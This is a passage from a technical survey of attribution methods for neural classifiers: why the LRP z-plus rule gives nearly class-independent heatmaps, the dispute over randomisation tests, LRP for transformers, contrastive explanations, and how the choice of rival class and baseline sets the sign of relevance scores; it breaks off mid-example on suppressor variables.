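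### Tests on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They also tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier whose skip connections carry signals past some of its layers. All results come from 200 images.

The random-logit test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The methods that converge, including the z-plus rule, had values very close to 1, and the others had values between 0.4 and 0.8. One example used the z-plus rule on VGG-16 to explain the same photograph as "Persian cat" and as "King Charles spaniel". After both heatmaps were rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the sum of the absolute differences between them (the L1 norm) was 0.000371.

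*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the parameter-randomisation test, which replaces trained weights with random ones, layer by layer or all at once, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The weights contain what a network has learned, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on them can't help find the network's faults. Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from the last layer to the first. The heatmaps of the converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even when some convolutional layers were random. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole heatmap, so the researchers also compared inverted heatmaps and used the higher SSIM.

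The third measure, cosine similarity convergence, leaves the network unchanged. It replaces the relevance at an upper layer with two sets of random numbers, passes both down through the network, and measures how closely the results align. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, so the lower layers have erased the difference between them. The median for the z-plus rule exceeded 0.999999 even on the small six-layer network. Almost every other method that modifies the backward pass reached at least 0.99 on the large networks. In convolutional layers, the measure compares directions separately at each position, so a high value there shows that the directions at each position have converged, but the heatmaps as a whole may still differ.

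Negative scores alone did not prevent convergence. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its heatmaps were noisier.

The basic rule, which keeps the signs, did not converge, but its scores can grow much larger than the class score they explain. Suppose each neuron in the two-neuron example passes 1.5 times its relevance to its counterpart below and −0.5 times its relevance to the other neuron. After five layers, the scores are 16.5 and −15.5 for A, and −15.5 and 16.5 for B. Both pairs still add up to 1, and the classes are easy to tell apart.

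These failures are easy to miss. Most photographs in the usual collections show only one kind of object, so a heatmap that highlights the object looks right for the correct class, and few people check the heatmap for a wrong class. Sixt and colleagues accept that the problem may not matter for every task. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, local detail may be enough to predict the disease, and there is little conflicting evidence.

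### Why DeepLIFT does not converge

DeepLIFT was the only other method in the comparison that modifies the backward pass and did not converge. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other. When negative relevance passes through a negative weight, it becomes positive relevance in the layer below.

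The z-plus rule passes back only positive relevance, so it can't represent a double negative. Suppose a hidden neuron responds to floppy ears and counts against "cat", and a pixel showing a pointed ear reduces that neuron's activity. The pixel is then evidence for "cat", because it suppresses a neuron that counts against "cat". But the z-plus rule gives that neuron no relevance, so the pixel can't receive any through it.

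Sixt and colleagues confirmed that this mixing matters by removing it, so that positive and negative relevance passed through separate chains of matrices. The positive chain consists of non-negative matrices, and multiplying two non-positive matrices also gives a non-negative one, so the theorem predicts that both chains converge. The altered method did converge, and was among the fastest to do so. Tracking positive and negative relevance separately is therefore not enough to preserve the information about the class.

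### Whether deep Taylor decomposition justifies the rules

Montavon and colleagues derived the z-plus rule from deep Taylor decomposition, and later researchers cited this derivation as a reason to trust the heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined whether the theory supports that trust.

A network of rectified linear units is made up of linear regions, within which its slopes are constant. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact if the input and the root lie in the same region, but can be badly wrong if they don't. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1), with x equal to 3. Its output is 2 and its slope is 1. At x = 0 both the output and the slope are 0, so using zero as the root gives a relevance of 0·3 = 0 instead of 2. A negative bias therefore doesn't make a blank input a valid root, contrary to what Montavon and colleagues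 assumed. The boundary at x = 1 works if one uses the slope on its active side, which gives 1·(3 − 1) = 2.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that applying the expansion one layer at a time doesn't enlarge the region in which a root may lie.

If the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to the gradient of the class score times the difference between the input and the root. If the root is zero, this is gradient times input, the kind of explanation that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

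If the roots move with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. In the example 3·x1 − 1·x2, the z-plus root lies at x1 = x2/3, so it moves with x2. To pass relevance down another layer, the method differentiates the relevance above, and the result depends on how fast the root moves. Suppose a neuron has the value a = 1, a slope of 1 and a root of 0.5, so its relevance is a − 0.5, or 0.5. If the root is fixed, the derivative of the relevance is 1. If the root is instead 0.5 + 3·(a − 1), the relevance at a = 1 is still 0.5, but its derivative is 1 − 3 = −2. The layer below would then receive relevance of the opposite sign, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one root to the other.

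Replacing the rectified linear units with smooth functions would remove the boundaries between regions. But each layer would then add a higher-order derivative, up to order n for a network of n layers, and it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked the roots that the practical rules imply, using 1,000 random inputs to an untrained three-layer network. Every rule they tested produced some roots outside the input's linear region, and some roots gave exactly the same output as the original input. An untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in trained networks. The study removes a theoretical argument for z-plus heatmaps, but one would still have to test whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

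### Different rules for different layers

The developers of LRP themselves reported heatmaps that hardly depended on the class. One of their remedies was to use the basic rule in the final dense layers and the z-plus or alpha-beta rule only in the convolutional layers below. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that this combination produces heatmaps that do change with the explained class. Other remedies subtract the heatmaps of rival classes.

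Sixt and colleagues had already tested the combination and found that it solves only part of the problem. On VGG-16, the heatmaps changed when they randomised the weights, but mainly because whole areas became stronger or weaker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the dense layers can adjust the heatmap in an 8-by-8 grid, but the detail within each cell stays nearly the same. Such a heatmap may correctly show that the upper left of a photograph matters for "cat", but the outline of an ear within that area is not evidence that the classifier used the ear's shape. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent convergence across the whole image, because the network's last layers have only 7 by 7 positions and even a few convolutions connect almost all of them.

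In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek tested heatmaps on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and found that z-plus heatmaps highlighted the objects the questions were about. They suggested that convergence might be a serious problem only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with heatmaps for a different question. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but changing the answer had almost no visible effect. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question can still influence the heatmap after the information about the answer is lost. A heatmap can therefore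 highlight the right object without explaining why the network chose its answer.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

Several developers of LRP have criticised the parameter-randomisation test itself. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Several LRP rules and guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, do badly on tests that randomise the network, but clearly outperform the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on tests that blur parts of the image in order of relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri's results on VGG-16 also favoured the z-plus rule over the basic rule in a test of the second kind.

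Binder and colleagues' first explanation is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2·cov + C) / (var1 + var2 + C)

where cov is the covariance of two heatmaps in a small patch, var1 and var2 are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is about 0.005, so a heatmap of pure noise gets an almost perfect result for changing when the weights change. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be why gradient methods do so well.

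Their second explanation is that part of a faithful heatmap should stay the same after randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the network doesn't either, whatever the weights above. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards and found that smooth areas such as a lake or grass had little relevance both before and after. In ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, randomising a single layer left the thousand class scores clearly correlated with their original values, because the skip connections carried much of the signal past that layer.

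Other results depend on how researchers set up the test. The 2018 experiments used absolute relevance scores, and Binder and colleagues cite later work in which Integrated Gradients failed with absolute scores but passed with signed ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test after failing the original.

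These criticisms weaken the test as a way to rank methods, but they do not affect most of the case against the z-plus rule. The theorem and the cosine measure use neither SSIM nor randomised weights. The random-logit test does use SSIM, but noise can explain only low similarity, not values near 1. Shared lower layers explain why heatmaps for a cat and a dog look partly alike, but hardly why they are almost identical when the network can distinguish the two animals. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good heatmap should depend on the network's weights.

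The good results in blurring tests don't rule out convergence. If a photograph shows a single object, a heatmap that finds the object will do well whether or not it is specific to the class. A harder test would be to blur the parts relevant to a wrong class and check whether that class's score falls more than the others.

Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be interpretable and took the low similarity between heatmaps as a sign that the heatmaps show which parts of an image the model uses. Given the results on noise, low similarity is only weak evidence of that.

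### LRP on transformers

The networks in these disputes are mostly older convolutional classifiers. Current language models are instead based on transformers, whose attention layers turn each word's representation into a weighted average of values computed from all the words. The network computes the weights from the same words, so the output involves products of weights and values that both depend on the input. A relevance method therefore needs a rule for dividing credit between them.

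*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP that divide relevance differently between the attention weights and the values. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP gives half to each and passes the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them. Both versions keep the signs of the products, so the theorem on non-negative matrices does not apply to them.

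Dividing relevance equally between factors makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. In an example from You and colleagues, the inputs to the product x1·x2·x3 are 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2, those two inputs receive 6 each and x3 receives 12. If it first multiplies x2 by x3, x1 receives 12 and the others 6 each, although the function is the same. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so leaving out one input at a time treats all three alike. But these three effects add up to 72, so a method that satisfies conservation could at best give each input 8.

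The researchers then tested BERT, a transformer language model from 2019, on two collections of film reviews. They masked one word at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated the changes with each method's relevance scores. They also removed words cumulatively, starting once with the least relevant word and once with the most relevant. A larger gap between the two results indicates a better method.

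| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On the short texts of SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute most of this difference to the step through the softmax function, especially in the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two methods agree with leave-one-out almost equally well.

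Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. Both versions of LRP had a larger removal gap than leave-one-out, more than twice as large on IMDB. If a long review contains several words of praise, masking one may barely change the classifier's output because the others remain. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't show that a relevance method is wrong about groups of words.

The experiments only test explanations of the predicted class, so they don't show whether either version gives clearly different heatmaps for two classes. A random-logit test on a transformer could answer that.

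### Whether the sign carries information

The convergence results are a reason to pass negative relevance back, but they do not show that negative scores in the final heatmap mark real counter-evidence. Many evaluations can't test whether negative scores do, because the signs are removed first. A pixel in a colour photograph has three relevance scores, one for each colour channel, and researchers often combine them by squaring them or dropping negative values.

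Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, propose Dual-Polarity Precision, a measure that keeps the sign of the relevance scores. An expert marks the part of an image that should contain the evidence, such as an infected area of a lung. The measure averages the share of positive relevance that falls inside the marked area and the share of negative relevance that falls outside it. If a method scatters positive and negative scores at random and the marked area covers 30% of the image, the shares are about 0.3 and 0.7, and their average is 0.5.

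Cedro and Chlebus applied the measure to five explanation methods, not including LRP, on eleven image classifiers, two of which were transformers. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on all three image collections. The highest value, 0.614, came from a method that shuffles patches between photographs and measures the loss of accuracy.

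Grad-CAM scored between 0.155 and 0.225 on photographs of pets, which the paper notes is clearly above 0, its baseline for methods that report only positive relevance. But a positive heatmap spread evenly over the image would score about 0.15 on these photographs, half the marked area's share of the image, and Grad-CAM's advantage over that is much smaller.

The measure assumes that counter-evidence lies outside the marked area, so a score near 0.5 doesn't prove that the signs are meaningless. A dog's pointed ears, for example, may be evidence against "dog" even though they lie inside its outline. The measure would count a correct negative score there as an error.

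Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested negative scores on a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. They used only test images that the network classified correctly. In each image, they kept a given percentage of the highest-scoring pixels, turned the rest black, and checked whether the network still recognised the digit. Their version of LRP keeps the signs and avoids the division by small sums that makes the basic rule unstable.

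When they ranked pixels by signed score, accuracy quickly rose above 95% as they kept more pixels, but it fell again between about 20% and 80%. They took this as a sign that the pixels with negative scores, which come last in this ranking, also matter. When they ranked by absolute score instead, the top 5% of pixels were enough for an accuracy above 98% for every digit. At smaller percentages, the signed ranking did better.

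The experiment shows that pixels with large negative scores matter to the decision, but not that they count against the correct digit. If they did, blackening them should have made that digit more likely, but it became less likely. One possible explanation is that black is not a neutral replacement on a grey background. Another is that these pixels lower the correct digit's score but lower other digits' scores even more, so removing them raises the other digits' scores by a larger amount.

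## Evidence compared with what: the rival class and the baseline input

A pixel can lower the score for "three" and still favour "three" if it lowers the scores for the other digits by more. Whether an input is evidence for a class therefore depends on the rival class. It also depends on the value the input might have had instead.

### An input that raises two classes equally

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, b for fur and c for pointed ears, and computes two class scores:

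cat = 3b + 2c

dog = 3b + 1c

If b and c both equal 1, the cat score is 5, the dog score is 4, and the softmax probability of "cat" is 0.73. Only the ears separate cat from dog, because subtracting the dog score from the cat score gives 0·b + 1·c. Removing the fur would lower the scores to 2 and 1 and leave the probability at 0.73, while removing the ears would make both scores 3 and lower the probability to 0.5. Yet weight times input divides the cat score into 3 for the fur and 2 for the ears, which makes the fur look like the main reason for the prediction.

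The relevance score of 3 is the correct answer to a different question. If the alternative to "cat" were "car", a class to which fur contributes nothing, the fur would be the stronger evidence. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that people who ask why a classifier chose one class usually also want to know why it did not choose another. A heatmap for the cat score alone can't show why the classifier rejected the other class.

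### What the probabilities leave open

Adding the same amount t to every class score does not change the probabilities. It multiplies every term in the softmax function by e^t, and this factor cancels:

e^(z + t) / Σ e^(z_k + t) = e^z / Σ e^(z_k)

*Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves the converse, that only adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In a numerical check, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) rewrote a random ten-class layer in 100 equivalent ways, each including a shift common to all class scores. Over 1,000 test points, the probabilities differed by at most 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between class scores, but not the scores themselves.

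Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* that the amount t can depend on the input, as long as it is the same for every class. The next table shows the example with a multiple of b added to both scores.

| Added to both scores | Cat score | Dog score | Relevance of b for "cat" | Relevance of b for "cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
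| 0 | 3b + 2c | 3b + 1c | 3 | 0 |
| −3b | 2c | 1c | 0 | 0 |
| −4b | −b + 2c | −b + 1c | −1 | 0 |

The three classifiers give the same probabilities for every input, yet the fur is evidence for "cat" in the first, irrelevant in the second and counter-evidence in the third. So when a network has more than one class score, the sign of a relevance score for a single class can depend on a part of the network that does not affect its decisions.

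Training does little to determine t, because the usual measure of error depends only on the probabilities and so its derivative with respect to t is zero. Lerma and Lucas used this freedom to build a network with unchanged outputs whose heatmaps for single class scores were badly wrong, and they think the same problem could arise by accident. Many programmers add a penalty on large weights during training, and this does favour one version. In a linear classifier, the penalty is smallest when each input's weights add up to zero over all classes, which in the example means 0 and 0 for b, and ½ and −½ for c. The fur then gets the right score, but this comes from the penalty rather than from anything in the photographs.

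Classifiers with a single score, such as Bach and colleagues' cat detector, avoid this problem because the score already compares two classes. Wang and Wang prove that, when gradient descent trains a two-class softmax classifier, the difference between its two sets of weights is equivalent to the single set of weights in such a detector.

### Subtracting the relevance of other classes

The z-plus rule produces nearly the same heatmap for every class, so one remedy is to subtract one heatmap from another. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, call this contrastive LRP:

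R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

R is the usual heatmap for the target class, and R_dual is a heatmap for its opposite, such as "not a zebra". In the first version of the method, R_dual starts with the target class's score divided equally among all other classes. The second version reverses the signs of the weights that lead into the target class, so its counter-evidence comes from the target's own score and doesn't involve the rival classes.

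Gu and colleagues tested ordinary LRP on photographs showing zebras and elephants together, and it highlighted both animals whichever class was being explained. Contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal that belonged to that class. It also did better in a pointing game, which checks whether the highest relevance scores fall inside a box drawn around the object.

In a further test on 50,000 photographs, they covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the highest relevance score and measured how far the class score fell. AlexNet is older and smaller than VGG-16.

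| Method | Fall in class score, AlexNet | Fall in class score, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, first version | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, second version | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On VGG-16 the gain over LRP is small, and guided backpropagation ranks first although its heatmaps hardly depend on the class. These results are not very surprising, because the test records only the target class's score. In the cat and dog example, removing the fur lowers the cat score by 3 and removing the ears lowers it by 2, so the test would rank a heatmap that points to the fur above one that points to the ears.

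Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to the equal division among the other classes. If the cat score is 5 and there are a thousand classes, "dog" receives a penalty of only 5/999, or 0.005, the same as "teapot". They start the propagation with the slopes of the target's probability instead:

- The target class t starts with p_t · (1 − p_t).
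- Every other class n starts with −p_t · p_n.

These starting values add up to zero, as in the first version of contrastive LRP, but now the most likely rival class gets the largest penalty. In a photograph of a spider's web, the method removed almost the whole spider from the heatmap for "spider web".

Iwana and colleagues also covered patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels, but measured the change in the target's probability, which covering the fur in the example would not affect. For the correct class, their softmax-gradient method beat both other forms of LRP, but Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better on patches of 5 by 5 pixels or more. For the second most probable class, the softmax-gradient method was best at every patch size. Covering the patch that ordinary LRP ranked highest made the second class more likely, presumably because the patch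 lay on the object of the first class. The softmax-gradient method did poorly when the target filled the whole image, and also when it was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce on a plate, because the penalties from other objects outweighed it.

Both methods set negative values to zero at the end, so neither shows counter-evidence. This can also hide a flaw, as in the cat and dog example. Under the z-plus rule, contrastive LRP divides the cat score of 5 into 3 for the fur and 2 for the ears. It then gives "dog" the same total of 5, divided into 3.75 for the fur and 1.25 for the ears. Subtracting the dog values from the cat values leaves −0.75 for the fur and 0.75 for the ears. Once the negative value is set to zero, the heatmap correctly shows only the ears.

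When the method explains "dog" instead, it divides the dog score of 4 into 3 for the fur and 1 for the rest, and divides the same total for "cat" into 2.4 and 1.6. The fur now receives 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so the heatmap shows it as evidence for "dog" rather than "cat", although it raises both scores equally. This happens because the method compares the fur's share of each score, 75% for "dog" and 60% for "cat", rather than the amount it adds to each. The softmax-gradient version has the same flaw because it also starts the two classes with equal and opposite totals.

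### Explaining the probability

Wang and Wang subtract explanations in their original size. If φ_t is any relevance score for class t, their weighted contrast is

φ_t − Σ α_s · φ_s

where the sum covers all the other classes, and α_s is the probability of class s divided by the total probability of those classes. With only cats and dogs, α for "dog" is 1, so the fur gets 3 − 3 = 0 and the ears get 2 − 1 = 1.

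With three or more classes, the choice of weights matters. Suppose the classifier also has a class "car" whose score is always 0. The table compares the weighted contrast for "cat" with two older schemes. One subtracts the average over all rivals, and the other subtracts only the strongest rival.

| Scheme | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score alone | 3 | 2 |
| Minus the average rival | 1.5 | 1.5 |
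| Minus the strongest rival | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.05 | 1.02 |

Averaging the rival classes gives an implausible rival as much weight as a serious one. On a network for 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that averaging left the heatmap almost unchanged. Subtracting only the strongest rival makes the heatmaps of the top two classes exact opposites. It also ignores the third class, even though in one photograph the bird's head supported the third class more than the first.

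The weighted contrast is closely related to the probability. For methods based on the slope at the actual input,

slope of p_t = p_t · (1 − p_t) · (slope of z_t − Σ α_s · slope of z_s)

so a user gets the same heatmap, up to its scale, by explaining the probability instead of the class score. The factor p_t · (1 − p_t) was Etmann and colleagues' reason to avoid probabilities. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the slope of the logarithm of the odds, which takes the rivals into account without shrinking as the network becomes more certain. For Integrated Gradients the two explanations are not exactly proportional, because the factor and the weights α_s change along the path from the baseline. Wang and Wang add that its inventors proposed it for probabilities while popular software often applies it to class scores, so two heatmaps with the same name may explain different quantities.

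In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". Blurring the areas that count against the albatross should make "albatross" more likely. Blurring the areas identified by ordinary Grad-CAM (without its final ReLU) lowered the albatross probability to below 0.05, while blurring those identified by the weighted version raised it to 0.835.

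### What a reproduction confirmed

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the main experiments with their own code and checked three claims.

The first claim is about changing every pixel of an image slightly, in the direction given by the sign of its relevance score. Wang and Wang reported for nine networks that following the weighted contrast raises both the target's probability and the network's accuracy, whereas following the explanation of the class score mainly raises that score. The review confirmed this only after Wang and Wang explained that they had changed pixels by up to 0.003, not the 0.001 stated in their paper. The published formula for the changes also contained errors.

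The second claim is that the weighted contrast finds the areas that decide between several likely classes. The researchers tested this on bird photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred either all the areas with negative relevance for that class or all those with positive relevance. The next table shows that class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes.

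| Areas left sharp | Grad-CAM, original study | Weighted, original study | Grad-CAM, review | Weighted, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive areas only | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative areas only | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In the original study, ordinary Grad-CAM's negative areas helped the second class slightly more than its positive areas did, so the sign of the relevance was almost no guide to which of two similar birds an area favoured. With the weighted contrast, the sign predicted the direction of the change in both studies. Filling the areas with zeros or average colours instead of blurring them gave similar results.

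The review did not reproduce the appearance of the original heatmaps. Its negative areas were much larger, and ordinary Grad-CAM showed more negative than positive area in every selected photograph, although Wang and Wang had reported the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two groups drew the heatmaps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its drawing method in enough detail to check.

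The third claim, that the approach carries over easily to other methods, was only partly true. It worked with the variant XGradCAM. With another, FullGrad, every relevance score was negative, so the heatmaps needed rescaling before they showed any contrast. Grad-CAM on a vision transformer mostly produced heatmaps unrelated to the image, with or without the contrast. A method that follows the attention weights back through the layers produced better heatmaps.

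Contrast also matters less when one class dominates. When the second class had a probability below 0.1, and usually close to zero, keeping only the positive areas gave the first class a probability of 0.981 under ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 under the weighted version. Keeping only the negative areas still produced somewhat different results, 0.442 and 0.351.

The reviewers call the gains "very expected", since a method that explains the probability should do well on a test that measures the probability. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the weighted contrast is a general improvement. They are stronger evidence against reading the sign of an ordinary heatmap as a preference between two classes, because the ordinary method failed there in a way that a user would not expect.

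### Choosing the rival class

The most probable rivals are not always the most informative ones. In a photograph discussed by Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, a network gave "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036 and "violin" 0.021. "Acoustic guitar" and "banjo" were competing labels for an object on the left, and "cello" and "violin" for one on the right. The weighted contrast for "cello" would give "acoustic guitar" half the weight and "violin" only 13%, so the heatmap would mostly show where the cello is, not why it isn't a violin.

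Xie and colleagues separate these two questions. They run the classifier on its training images and group the classes that often appear together among its top predictions. For a new image, they contrast the groups with one another to locate the object, then contrast the classes within each group. In the example, the lower body of the instrument favoured "cello", and the middle of the strings favoured "violin".

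They tested whether people could match each of two heatmaps to its class name. Guessing would be right half the time. Sixty postgraduate students of machine learning and sixty first-year students took part, and each saw only one kind of heatmap.

| Heatmaps | Accuracy, postgraduates | Accuracy, first-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Each class explained separately | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Each class against all others | 0.57 | 0.51 |
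| Two-stage contrast | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The participants who saw separate heatmaps did no better than chance. The matching task shows that people can tell contrastive heatmaps apart, but they could also match a heatmap that only highlights what they expect of a cello. Xie and colleagues therefore also tested the heatmaps by deleting the highlighted pixels. Deleting those chosen by the two-stage heatmaps lowered the target's probability relative to its rivals more effectively than deleting those chosen by the others. Their method drops negative values, as the two LRP methods do, so a reader has to look at the violin's heatmap to see what counts against the cello.

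### How the baseline sets the sign

Even if the rival class is fixed, an input's contribution still depends on the baseline. In the classifier 3·x1 − x2, an x2 of 1 contributes −1 with a baseline of 0 and +1 with a baseline of 2.

Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline by definition, since it multiplies an input's difference from the baseline by the model's average slope between the two. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats the difference and the slope separately, which helps show where a score's sign comes from. In a linear model the slope is constant, so changing the baseline can change the sign only of the difference. In other models it can also change the sign of the average slope.

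Suppose a network detects medium grey by computing the score 1 − |2x − 1| for a pixel of brightness x, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A pixel of brightness 0.8 has a score of 0.4. It is 0.8 brighter than a black baseline, and the average slope between them is 0.5, so its relevance is 0.4. It is 0.3 brighter than a medium grey baseline, and the average slope between them is −2, so its relevance is −0.6. Changing the baseline from black to grey turns the pixel from evidence for the class into evidence against it, even though the pixel is brighter than both baselines.

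SHAP usually replaces missing inputs with values from a set of background cases, which act as the baseline. In a linear model with independent inputs where x2 has a weight of −1, the relevance of x2 is −1 times the difference between its value and the background average. If x2 is a blood measurement of 1, an analyst will report −1 using a background of healthy people with an average of 0, but +1 using hospital patients with an average of 2. Both scores are correct, but a reader needs to know the background to interpret the sign.

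For a method that satisfies conservation relative to a baseline, the relevance scores for "cat" against "dog" add up to a difference of differences:

(cat − dog at the actual input) − (cat − dog at the baseline)

Suppose a network prefers "cat" to "dog" by 1 point on a photograph, but prefers "dog" by 2 points on a black image used as the baseline. The relevance scores then add up to 3, because they account for the full shift from "dog" to "cat" and not only for the 1-point lead "cat" has on the photograph.

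### Proposals for the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, usually a black image for photographs. The second condition is necessary because adding small misleading patterns to an image can also bring its score near zero, and those patterns would then show up in the explanation.

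Requiring a baseline to have a near-zero class score means little if one can add the same amount to all the class scores without changing the decision. The requirement makes sense for probabilities, and with a thousand classes a baseline can have a low probability for every class. With only two classes, such as cat and dog, it can't, because a low probability for one means a high probability for the other.

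A black baseline also gives no relevance to black pixels. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises this objection, which applies to every input at or near its baseline value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that the path from a black image to a photograph begins with images unlike any in the training data. The network's slopes on those images can be almost anything, yet they still enter the average.

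Random noise is another common baseline and avoids the bias against dark pixels. But noise is no closer to the training data than a black image is, and different random images give different heatmaps.

The average of the training data is closer to real cases, but it may never occur in practice. If a pixel is always either black or white, its average is grey. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this point about models of physical systems, where the mean state may be physically impossible. The paper also tested Integrated Gradients with this baseline on the Lorenz system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection. All three variables appeared to have little importance near the centre of the system's range, which is expected because values there are close to the baseline.

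Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline keeps the path closer to realistic images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 photographs, using a test where higher scores are better. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which replaces the straight path with one that adds coarse structure before fine detail, varied less across the baselines, scoring between 0.314 and 0.345. But blurring keeps large areas of colour. If a network recognises a polar bear partly by a broad patch of white, the patch looks the same in the baseline and receives almost no relevance.

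Averaging the explanations over many baselines drawn from the data avoids relying on a single odd image, but opposite results may cancel out. If half of the baselines set x2 to 0 and half set it to 2, an actual value of 1 gets a relevance of −1 from the first half and +1 from the second. The average is 0, the same as for an input that the model does not use.

Other proposals use the classifier to find a baseline. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists one such baseline, an image close to the actual one that makes the classifier as uncertain as possible between the classes. Searching for this image can produce the misleading patterns that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about.

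A generative network can reduce this risk by turning the photograph into a realistic one that the classifier no longer assigns to the class. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a method of this kind, MedXGAN, which also replaces the straight path with a series of generated images. If the generated image shows a dog in the same pose as the cat, the baseline and the rival class are both explicit, and the heatmap shows which differences between the two animals mattered to the classifier. The heatmap also depends on the generator. If the generator changes the background along with the ears, the background can receive relevance. If it leaves the ears unchanged, they receive none, even though the classifier uses them.

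## Inputs that the model uses although they say nothing about the class

Even when the rival class and the baseline are fixed, an input that carries no information about the class can have a large relevance score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a classifier that has a patient's age as an input can correct for it and diagnose the disease more accurately. Age is then a suppressor variable, which means that the model uses it to cancel noise in another input although it is statistically unrelated to the class.

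### A worked example

Let y be 1 for cases that belong to the class and −1 for all others, and let the classifier have two inputs:

x1 = y + d

x2 = d

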